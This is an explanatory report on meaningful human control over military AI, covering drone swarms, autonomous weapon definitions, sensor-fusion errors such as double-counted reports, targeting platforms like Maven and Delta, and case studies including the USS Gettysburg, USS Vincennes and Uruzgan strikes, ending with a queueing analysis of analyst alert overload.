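# Human-machine teaming and autonomous swarms in military systems: what meaningful human control requires

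## What are human-machine teams and robotic swarms?

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and partly autonomous machines that depend on each other to finish it. A robotic swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves toward a common goal, while people direct the group as a whole instead of each robot. Armed forces want both for scouting, air defence and attack, and some already use early versions. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply such systems across the American military, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

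Human-machine teams and robotic swarms both raise the question of how much of a decision to use force still rests with a person. Diplomats and lawyers discuss this question in terms of meaningful human control, a disputed standard for how much human influence over the use of force is required, and what kind.

### The steps of a strike

US targeting doctrine (Department of Defense, 2018) divides a strike into six steps: find, fix (locate), track, target (select and approve), engage and assess. Soldiers call this the kill chain. The department has since revised the doctrine, and the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) reports 50 changed definitions, but the older sequence still shows where people and machines are involved. Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck, parked at the edge of a wood.

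First, a radar or a drone's camera detects something that may or may not matter. Analysts may treat it as a possible target, pass it to planners who work on a slower timeline, keep looking, or drop it and perhaps add it to a list of things that forces must not strike. Software can do the first sorting by flagging shapes that resemble launchers. Staff then point more sensors at the object to confirm what it is and its exact location. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed, which determines how much time is left for the remaining steps. After that, a person, a program or a drone has to keep the object in view until the strike has had its effect. If they lose it, they have to locate it again, and may have to start over from detection.

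Most of the law applies at the selection step. Staff check the launcher against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, match a weapon to the target, and obtain approval. A decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends targets or actions but does not itself apply force, can rank the candidate targets and suggest the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not count such software as an autonomous weapon if a human makes a decision between its output and the use of the weapon. An autonomous weapon carries out the selection step itself by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, the stored description of what it may strike. Staff must therefore make their checks beforehand and in general terms, not on this particular launcher.

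To engage a target, a commander sends an order, and whoever is to fire has to receive and understand it. Identification continues until the moment of firing, because a bus may pull up beside the truck. A machine can also do part of the work at this stage. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps chose in July 2026, automatically tracks drones and aims a gun at them. After the strike, someone assesses the damage, possibly with software that compares images from before and after, and decides whether to strike again.

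When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, finding and locating a target nearly merge into one step, and approval becomes much shorter. Under the 2018 doctrine, staffs should make as many decisions about fleeting targets as they can in advance. A faster strike can therefore involve just as much human judgement, but more of it happens before anyone has seen the target. US commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, as Task & Purpose reported in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That distinction is clear enough for a gun that fires unprompted, but less clear for a ranked list that an officer has a minute to approve.

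### Teams and autonomous weapons

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a teammate from a tool by a feedback loop in which the person and the machine each change what the other does. For example, an operator sends a drone into defended airspace under set rules, the drone classifies objects there without help, and the classifications change the operator's next order. Artillery has no such loop, because a gunner can predict roughly what a shell will do and the gun produces no information of its own that the gunner must take into account. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a scientific review by the US National Academies, also bases its account of teams on interdependence, which means that a team's performance is not the sum of what its members do separately. Software and an operator that each do well when tested alone may therefore still make a poor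 team.

The machine in a human-machine team can be software alone. Kaushal and colleagues use "teaming" mainly for physical tasks and "collaboration" when software helps people think, while the Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) urged the Pentagon to use "teaming" for both. The broader usage is more practical because one strike may involve both a drone and a recommendation program.

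An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ICRC (2026) and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, use nearly the same words. The ICRC is troubled that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not require recent AI. Israel's Harpy, which has detected and attacked radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition, as Just Security notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

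A Pentagon directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, identify and track candidates, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive doesn't make clear whether a person has selected those tanks.

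### When many drones are a swarm

*Robotic Swarms*, by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sets no minimum number of robots for a swarm. Two robots can be a swarm if they coordinate their actions toward a shared goal, which requires them to exchange information by radio or by observing one another. Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) also makes coordination the criterion, and calls a mass attack without internal coordination a "proto-swarm".

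The salvo of more than 100 drones that Iran sent toward Israel in June 2025 was not a swarm by this test. Crews load a route into the Shahed-136 before launch, and it generally cannot send information back or receive a new course, according to *How Drone Swarms Work* in Scientific American. When defenders shot one down, no other drone could take over its target. Four guided bombs that the US Air Force dropped in 2021 did qualify as a swarm, because they exchanged data in flight to decide which would hit each target. The difference matters for control as well as tactics, because a person chose where each drone in the salvo would fly, whereas a swarm may match weapons to targets after launch. In this respect, the simpler Iranian attack is easier to trace to a human choice.

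Many cases fall in between. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours that mark their order of priority, and if the first misses, the next one, which follows it by camera, takes over the target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn and take its followers with it. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* points to a cheaper intermediate option, a salvo under one operator with a few automatic responses to threats. A contributor to War on the Rocks uses a much stricter definition, in which a real swarm has no central controller or lead drone, and 500 drones flying scripted formations for one operator do not qualify. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists agree, but includes centrally directed groups, as policy discussions usually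 do.

A heterogeneous swarm combines robots of different types, such as aircraft and ground vehicles, or robots with different sensors or roles. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer has fielded a very small one. According to The Straits Times, a single operator uses a scout drone to find a target, and two bomber drones then engage it automatically. The firm has tested groups of up to 25. In 2019 Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be a few decades away. That forecast proved too slow, although some Ukrainian analysts say mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away.

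### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of these weapons usually classify them by the person's role. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of the second type in which the machine selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it. Just Security matches the first type roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" autonomous ones. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The revised directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard than human approval of each action.

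The labels describe how people operate a weapon, and the same hardware can fit either one. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. According to Just Security, a weapon that could run autonomously is semi-autonomous in practice because its users choose to run it that way.

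The term "on the loop" also doesn't settle what the supervisor can prevent. The Pentagon's definition requires that operators be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The National Academies use the phrase for systems so fast, or so busy, that people aren't expected to step in before an error, only to switch the system off or adjust it afterwards. Supervisors in this second sense can stop later bad strikes but not the first.

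A human's approval of each action can be hollow, according to Verbruggen, because the operator may have lost track of the situation or may accept the machine's recommendation without assessing it. The Cipher Brief, writing about Ukraine, says the risk of such rubber-stamping grows as recommendations come faster. Holland Michel (2026) makes a related complaint about supervision in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, arguing that people can have the means of control without exercising judgement, as with a kill switch that nobody will ever touch.

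People also differ in how much of a system's behaviour they can change. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. Before a mission, commanders of the naval Aegis system write rules for how it may operate, and someone must insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose from modes that its designers programmed. Both systems have a human in charge, but the Aegis commander can fit the system's behaviour to the mission much more closely.

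### The case for and against more autonomy

Swarms appeal to armies first because they could let one person handle many drones. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to fly and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. Cost is another attraction. Scientific American puts the price of a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, against $1 million or more for a missile of similar range, so an attacker can afford to lose most of a salvo.

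A remotely piloted drone also depends on a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. When Ukraine sent 117 quadcopters against Russian air bases in June 2025, pilots flew them remotely, but onboard software that could recognise bombers took over if the signal failed. Verbruggen explains that decentralised swarms are more resilient still, since they need less contact with an operator and have no leader whose loss would stop the group. The Cipher Brief finds that Ukrainian forces mostly use autonomy for the limited tasks of final guidance, flying through jamming and avoiding collisions, and rarely for independent target selection.

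Kaushal and colleagues also cite speed as a benefit, along with fewer deaths on one's own side, since robots can clear bombs or enter heavily defended airspace in place of soldiers. But they caution that repair and supply crews may grow as operator numbers fall, and that an enemy will have strong reason to target the few operators who remain. They expect states in a total war to keep fighting after their machines are gone, with human losses much like those of earlier wars.

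The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons struggle to tell civilians from combatants, or to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that more complex AI will make the weapons' effects harder to predict. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported a call to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately foresee and weapons that target people. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses unpredictability by requiring a weapon to finish its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. This restricts where a mistake can happen but does less to limit who is harmed.

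JURIST argues that the law has not yet settled who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong person. In the case of the scattered tank formation, for example, if a drone unlawfully strikes a vehicle that was never in the formation, the commander can truthfully reply that the approval did not cover that vehicle.

Another objection is that letting a machine decide when to use force against people violates their dignity. Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who said it reduces them to "zeros and ones". A later report from the group, quoted by Common Dreams, says this would be true even if the weapon made no errors. Better sensors might reduce the concern about civilians, and clearer law might reduce the concern about responsibility, but neither would resolve the objection about dignity. That objection has little force against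 a gun that shoots down drones.

The underlying dispute is whether a person who sets goals for many machines, or approves what they propose, still controls the use of force. In *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful when someone supervises a drone fleet but cannot intervene in time, or approves a target that an opaque system chose for reasons the operator cannot follow. Holland Michel describes, but does not share, a generous view in which control can be spread over everyone who designs, programs and deploys the weapon, so the person at the screen need not supply all of it. On the strict view, someone has to judge the particular attack, and a commander who cannot foresee what a swarm will strike, or an officer who cannot assess a recommendation, has approved an attack without judging it. Experiments can settle part of the dispute,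 for example by measuring how often people notice a wrong recommendation, but not how much of the judgement a person may properly hand over.

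## How does a sensor network build a picture of targets?

An officer who approves a strike has usually seen only a symbol on a map, not the target itself. The symbol represents a sensor track, the network's running record of one object's position, movement and presumed identity. Software builds tracks by sensor fusion, combining readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. The officer's judgement can be no better than that estimate unless enough of the estimate's history is still visible for someone to spot a mistake.

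### From readings to a track

Suppose a radar and a drone's camera are both pointing at a missile launcher parked beside a wood. The radar must first detect the launcher. Hills, trees and rain also return echoes, so the software registers a detection only when an echo exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the radar more likely to miss a launcher.

A rate of false tracks that one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network of ships, according to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an account of a US Navy air-defence network by the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived it. But once one ship has located a target, another can search that exact spot with a lower detection threshold and pick the target up at much longer range. *Upstream Data Fusion* (Newman and Mitzel, 2013), from the same laboratory, describes fusing data from an earlier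 stage of processing, including previously unused readings, and reports a better balance between detections and false alarms.

Next, the software has to decide whether two readings come from the same object. Suppose the radar puts a vehicle 100 m along the edge of the wood, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of its error) of 20 m, and the camera puts one at 130 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m. If both sensors are detecting the same vehicle and their errors are independent, the gap between the readings has a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 m. The software would therefore normally treat readings 30 m apart as one vehicle, while a gap of 100 m would suggest two. A two-second error in the camera's clock would by itself produce a 30 m gap if the vehicle were moving at 15 m a second.

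To estimate the position, the software weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The radar gets a weight of 1/400 and the camera 1/100, so the camera counts four times as much:

(1 × 100 + 4 × 130) / 5 = 124 m

The sum of the weights gives the precision of the result. Since 1/400 + 1/100 = 1/80, the fused variance is 80 and the standard deviation is about 8.9 m, slightly better than the camera alone. For a moving vehicle, the software repeatedly predicts the vehicle's current position, widens the margin of error to allow for turns and changes of speed, and fuses the prediction with the next reading.

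The 8.9 m figure holds only if the two readings have been correctly matched to the same truck, because the formula gives the same precision however far apart the readings are. If there were two trucks by the wood, 30 m apart, the formula would give a single position somewhere between them.

The network then has to identify the vehicle and share the track with whoever needs it. Sharing can introduce errors into a position that the first node estimated correctly.

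### When one report counts twice

In a central network, every sensor sends its readings to one place for fusion. The software can trace each reading to its source and discard repeats. But raw readings take up a lot of radio capacity, and if the centre goes down, everyone loses the picture. Alternatively, each node, such as a ship, a drone or a command post, can fuse the data it has and pass on the result. This takes less capacity and survives the loss of any one node, but the recipient gets a finished estimate and often can't tell what went into it.

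Suppose the drone sends its camera reading (130 m, give or take 10 m) straight to a command post, and also to a ground vehicle that relays it as its own track. The command post now has two identical reports. If its software treats them as independent, the weights add up to 1/50 and the standard deviation shrinks from 10 m to 7.1 m, although both reports come from a single measurement of the truck. Adding the radar reading then gives 127 m with a standard deviation of 6.7 m, instead of the correct 124 m with a standard deviation of 8.9 m.

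Passing estimates around a loop does more damage than repeating a report once. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two robots that take turns sending each other their estimates, each treating whatever it receives as new evidence. If each starts with one independent reading accurate to 10 m, combining the two readings correctly gives an error of 7.1 m. After six messages, the naive calculation gives 2.2 m, and the figure keeps shrinking as long as the exchange continues. That could easily change a decision, for example if there is a house 8 m from the estimated position.

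Covariance intersection is a well-known safeguard. Instead of adding both weights in full, the software takes a fraction ω of one and the remaining fraction, 1 − ω, of the other. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two reports, the fused variance V follows from:

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

For the two copies of the camera reading, V is 100 for every ω, so the standard deviation stays at 10 m. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same point with two estimates of equal variance, where assuming independence yields a gain in precision that the data may not support. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) calls such methods conservative because they guarantee that the result does not understate the error. This guarantee holds only if no incoming report understates its own error.

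Covariance intersection loses precision when the reports really were independent. With the radar at 100 m and the camera at 130 m, the best choice of ω gives the radar no weight and leaves the estimate at 130 m, give or take 10 m. The method does better when sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar is accurate to 10 m in one direction and 40 m in the other, and a camera is the reverse. Covariance intersection then gives an accuracy of 13.7 m in both directions, compared with 9.7 m if the errors were known to be independent.

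*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats covariance intersection as a fallback. Where possible, nodes should share only the new information in their latest readings, because it is less likely to overlap with what other nodes already have. The book also advises engineers to keep comparing observed errors with those the software predicts, since a persistent mismatch suggests that they have overlooked a correlation or a timing fault.

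The Navy used a more expensive approach in the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which the Johns Hopkins engineers conceived in the early 1970s and first tried at sea in 1990. Ships in a CEC network send one another unfiltered measurements of range, bearing and elevation. Each ship combines all the measurements itself, weighting each sensor by its accuracy, so every ship should produce identical tracks and the network doesn't depend on a central node. According to the laboratory's 1995 account, this required 30 microprocessors per ship, a data link several orders of magnitude more capable than ordinary tactical ones, and caesium clocks that agreed to within microseconds.

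These tracks are precise enough for a ship to guide a missile to an aircraft that its own radar has never detected. The laboratory calls this "essentially transparent" to operators, meaning that they hardly notice it. It also means a crew may be firing entirely on data from other ships. CEC remains in service, and NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-engineering command, describes it as a cornerstone of the Aegis air-defence system.

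### Knowing what an object is

A sensor network can locate an object to within a few metres and still be completely wrong about what it is. Extra readings improve identification less than location, partly because labels can't be averaged. If two readings put an object at 100 m and 130 m, a distance in between may be a better estimate than either, but if one reading is labelled a bus and the other a launcher, there is no useful label in between.

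Image classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each label that is easy to misread. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of launchers, wrongly flags 5% of other trucks, and is searching an area with one launcher for every 100 other trucks. It will flag five other trucks for every 0.9 launchers on average, so a flagged vehicle has only about a 15% chance of being a launcher. A second flag from an independent sensor with the same error rates would raise that chance to about 76%. If the software counts a relayed copy of the first flag as a second sighting, it will also calculate 76%, even though the actual chance is still about 15%.

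Deception exploits the same weakness by making sensors err in the same way. A plywood launcher that fools one camera will probably fool another, so the second camera adds very little. A sensor that measures something different, such as heat or radio emissions, is more useful, although the enemy may respond by heating the decoy. In 1995 the Johns Hopkins engineers were already concerned about disguised aircraft and ships hiding among commercial traffic.

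To identify aircraft, navies rely heavily on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines the answers with other evidence, such as an aircraft's speed and its position relative to borders and airways. One ship can set the rules for combining this evidence, which all the others then apply. This stops two ships from giving the same aircraft different labels, but it also means that their agreement doesn't independently confirm the label.

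An IFF reply is good evidence of a friend. A missing reply is much harder to interpret, because neither an enemy nor a friend with broken equipment will answer. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had labeled the first jet a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The network tracked the jet's position accurately enough for the cruiser's missile to hit it, after both crew members had ejected.

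Several of the systems used to identify aircraft had been failing. The cruiser's IFF sometimes displayed stale returns or failed to correlate with CEC, and Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft exchange positions, had been losing its connection for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that Link 16 went down for about three hours on the night of the shooting but came back more than two hours before the jet was hit. At some point the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was faulty, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply.

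Once a track has a wrong label, later radar returns can make it look more reliable than it is, because they sharpen its position and lengthen its history without testing the label. In this case, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, but the Gettysburg fired both of its missiles between 11:25 and 11:26.

The equipment's share of the blame is debatable. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem had turned up "across the board", not only on cruisers. Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the commanding officer, and found that the information available to him, taken together, did not justify firing. They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy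 releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only training, backup on the cruiser and cohesion across the group, not the faulty systems.

### Maven and Delta

CEC fuses measurements from radars of known accuracy. The Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta take in far more varied material, including documents, satellite images and soldiers' reports, and nobody can state the error in most of it as a standard deviation.

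Maven belongs to the US government, and the data company Palantir builds it. A Pentagon official said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version of Maven US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources, and that the number has since grown. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts can check the labels. On the same screen, a user can compare the weapons within reach, ranked by software, then order the strike and watch the result. Language models can look for patterns across thousands of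 these detections. This work used to take eight or nine separate systems, some of which produced paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, says staff then spent 97% of their time gathering data.

So "fusion" in Maven seems to mean largely that everything appears on one map. This helps an analyst compare a radar image with a video, but it differs from the arithmetic in CEC. CSIS does not explain how the software weighs sources that disagree, or whether it can detect that two reports have a common origin.

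A shared map also can't show information that never reaches it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit a girls' school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, killing 156 people, according to Amnesty International. The building had once been part of the base, but a fence had separated the two by 2016. Just Security reports that the school was still listed as military in the Defense Intelligence Agency's data. An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the authoritative target database. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, citing a Washington Post account of the Pentagon's investigation, reports that Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to catch stale data. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

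The targeting system carried warnings that some records were out of date. Commanders approved some strikes anyway to save time, according to CNN's sources in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The warnings gave a record's age, but commanders could have learned what had changed from the analyst's note. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who did not compare old photographs with new ones had little reason to doubt the label.

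*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that analysts had also updated mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites. That order makes sense for recording locations, since buildings don't move, but it is riskier for recording what a building is used for, because a barracks can become a school.

Delta started as a digital map that Ukrainian volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* reports that in its early years, weak checking let wrong entries pile up until commanders struggled to tell which reported equipment was really there. More than 200,000 military personnel now use Delta. Germany is set to be the first NATO country to adopt it, though without access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first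 NATO country to use DELTA*).

Troops add more than 8 million objects to Delta's map each month, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Delta also carries over 75,000 video streams a day, and a program called Avengers searches streams from the battlefield for enemy equipment. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that Avengers can find camouflaged vehicles and distinguish decoys from real ones, but gives no error rate for either task.

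Delta is a central network that keeps its data on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, and its users need an internet connection. A target can still be counted twice, because many Ukrainian units also use a separate program, Kropyva, which exchanges data with Delta but is not fully integrated with it. A scout and a drone crew could enter the same tank in different programs, and unless someone matches the two entries, the map would show two tanks or one with a false confirmation.

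### What reaches the screen

Delta preserves the source of a track better than it preserves the other information a track could carry. Each object on the map has a classification, an image and details of where the report came from, so a user can contact the soldier who made it. CEC operators could call up a display showing which sensors were contributing to a track, the track's history and the identification rules that applied. In both systems the user has to look up this information, and is less likely to do so when a missile appears to be approaching or the map shows thousands of other objects.

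The age of a sighting is easier to overlook. Delta never deletes data, which helps users follow how a position has changed but makes the date of each entry more important. A truck that was moving at 15 m a second when the drone lost sight of it could be 4.5 km away five minutes later. An accurate display would show this uncertainty as a steadily growing circle around the last sighting. A fixed symbol hides it, and so does a symbol that keeps moving along a predicted route.

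A single symbol also doesn't show how uncertain the label is. In Maven, a yellow box marks where a model has detected something, but the box alone looks the same whether a vehicle is almost certainly a launcher or has a 15% chance of being one. Displaying the classifier's score beside the box would help only if users knew how often the classifier is right in that kind of terrain and how many harmless trucks are in the area.

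The rejected alternatives are probably the hardest information to recover. Matching software may have compared a one-truck explanation with a two-truck one, and a classifier may have scored "launcher" at 55% and "crane lorry" at 40%, but the operator often sees only the chosen result. An officer who could see both scores would have good reason to ask for another look. On the Gettysburg, the alternative that mattered was a friendly jet whose reply the ship had failed to register. The crew did not know IFF was faulty, so they were unlikely to think of it.

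## What happens when sensors produce more than people can read?

Information overload sets in when reports arrive faster than people can assess them. Correct information can then be on a screen but go unnoticed until it is too late to act on. The lawyer noticed symbols marking the Gettysburg's supposed missile as friendly in the same minute that the ship fired. Overload also affects headquarters on land. According to the U.S. Army's *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation*, the 101st Airborne Division needs to change how its staff handle the large volume of data on the operations floor.

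### A queue of alerts

Suppose software sends an analyst alerts such as "possible launcher at the edge of the wood", and each takes 30 seconds on average to assess, so the analyst can handle 120 an hour. If alerts came at that rate, evenly spaced, and each took exactly 30 seconds, none would have to wait. In practice, several may arrive together, and some take much longer than others.

The simplest standard model of a queue assumes that alerts arrive at random, that assessment times also vary at random (many short, a few long), and that the analyst takes alerts in order of arrival. If λ alerts arrive per hour and the analyst can handle μ per hour, the average time T from an alert's arrival to the end of its assessment, in hours, is:

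T = 1/(μ − λ)

At 60 alerts an hour, T is 1/60 of an hour, or one minute, half of it spent waiting. At 110 an hour, T is six minutes, even though the analyst is idle 8% of the time. At 119 an hour, T is a full hour. Above 120, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit. At 150 alerts an hour, the backlog grows by 30 alerts every hour.

Interruptions can leave a busy analyst unable to keep up. If radio calls and chat messages add five seconds to each assessment because the analyst has to find their place again, capacity falls to about 103 an hour. Alerts arriving at 110 an hour, which used to take six minutes each to clear, would then pile up indefinitely.

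Analysts usually hurry or skip whatever looks least urgent rather than let a backlog build up. An analyst who cuts the average to 20 seconds can clear 180 alerts an hour with no recorded delay, but has no time for a second look. After a 2018 US strike in Somalia, a military inquiry attributed a revised assessment mainly to the later reviewers having more time, according to records published by The Intercept. They could go over the video methodically, while the original analysts had felt pressure to deliver quickly.

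Analysts in a hurry are most likely to neglect evidence that conflicts with their current picture, because checking it means going back over earlier reports, while a report that fits can be accepted in a moment. People under pressure also narrow their attention to whatever seems most urgent. But a lighter load isn't always safer. After hours of watching an empty road, a person's attention drifts, and they may miss the one truck that matters.

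### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Unlike the Gettysburg, the Vincennes did not have faulty equipment. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. The system's tapes show an airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but the captain, Will Rogers, was told it was an F-14, descending and gaining speed.

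The F-14 label came from an operator whose identification equipment read replies only from a selected area. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, but the selected area did not move with the airliner. For almost 90 seconds the equipment kept reading replies from around the airfield, and it may have picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. The Aegis system never attached that code to the airliner.

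A crew member then began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude. Fogarty could not establish why. The man may have read out the shrinking distance as if it were altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that expectation. Several others later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner was at nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The tapes show the airliner at 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

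The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console, but passed on the spoken reports without checking them against it. Rogers's own large screens could not show altitude in real time, though Fogarty considered it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one gun out of action and the ship turning hard at 30 knots. He later recalled 16 indicators that had counted towards his decision. Some he already knew, such as the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, but checking all 16 at 30 seconds each would have taken eight minutes.

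About three minutes before the launch, someone stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Two crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly concluded that it was an airliner. They recalled telling an officer, who did not remember hearing it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone, and General George Crist of Central Command thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and not answering warnings. A better display would have removed the altitude error but might not have saved the airliner.

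### Uruzgan, 2010

American forces had much more time before their helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, killing up to 23 civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The officer commanding American troops in a village seven miles away could not see the vehicles and depended on what the drone's crew reported.

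The crew in Nevada watched the video, talked over an intercom, spoke by radio to an air controller with the troops, and read chat messages from video analysts in Florida. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst watched the screen and another typed conclusions, which a screener sent by chat to an intelligence coordinator in the crew's trailer. The coordinator read them to the pilot, who chose what to tell the controller. The controller then told the commander. An observation therefore passed through five people between the analyst who made it and the commander.

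Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the exchanges from the investigation file. At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported a child near one vehicle, and two minutes later, two children. The crew objected angrily, and the pilot passed the message on as "two possible children". Soon after 7:10 the lead screener wrote that the vehicles were too far from American troops to be flanking them. Nobody passed this on to the ground commander, who believed insurgents were carrying out a flanking manoeuvre.

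Overload explains only part of this failure. The crew read the messages about children within moments and didn't believe them. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) attributes the strike to inaccurate reporting by the crew and poorly functioning command posts, and does not mention overload. The screeners also made mistakes, at one point counting 21 military-age men and no women, although there were women in the vehicles. More prominent chat messages would probably not have changed the pilot's mind, but a direct line from the screeners to the controller could have let the commander hear that the screeners disagreed with the crew.

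The command post in Kandahar might have caught the mistake. Its night-duty officer, three weeks into the job, usually monitored eight to ten operations at once, though this was the main one that night. He acknowledged reports without questioning them and made no log entry for two hours, while three senior officers slept. An investigator called this "a pretty passive kind of watching", which sounds more like attention drifting during a quiet shift than like overload.

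In the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, senior officers say that drones have made it much easier to tell friend from foe. But drone video can also lead commanders to decide before they fully understand what they are seeing.

### Ways to reduce the load

When a queue is close to its limit, small changes have large effects. For the analyst who receives 110 alerts an hour, the same model gives these averages:

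| Change | Time from arrival to end of assessment |
|---|---|
| None | 6 min |
| A clearer display saves 5 seconds per alert | 1 min 46 s |
| A second analyst shares the queue | 38 s |
| Software discards half the alerts | 55 s |
| Software puts 10 urgent alerts an hour first | 1 min for urgent alerts, 6 min 30 s for the rest |

The model measures only delay. Each change can also introduce mistakes of its own.

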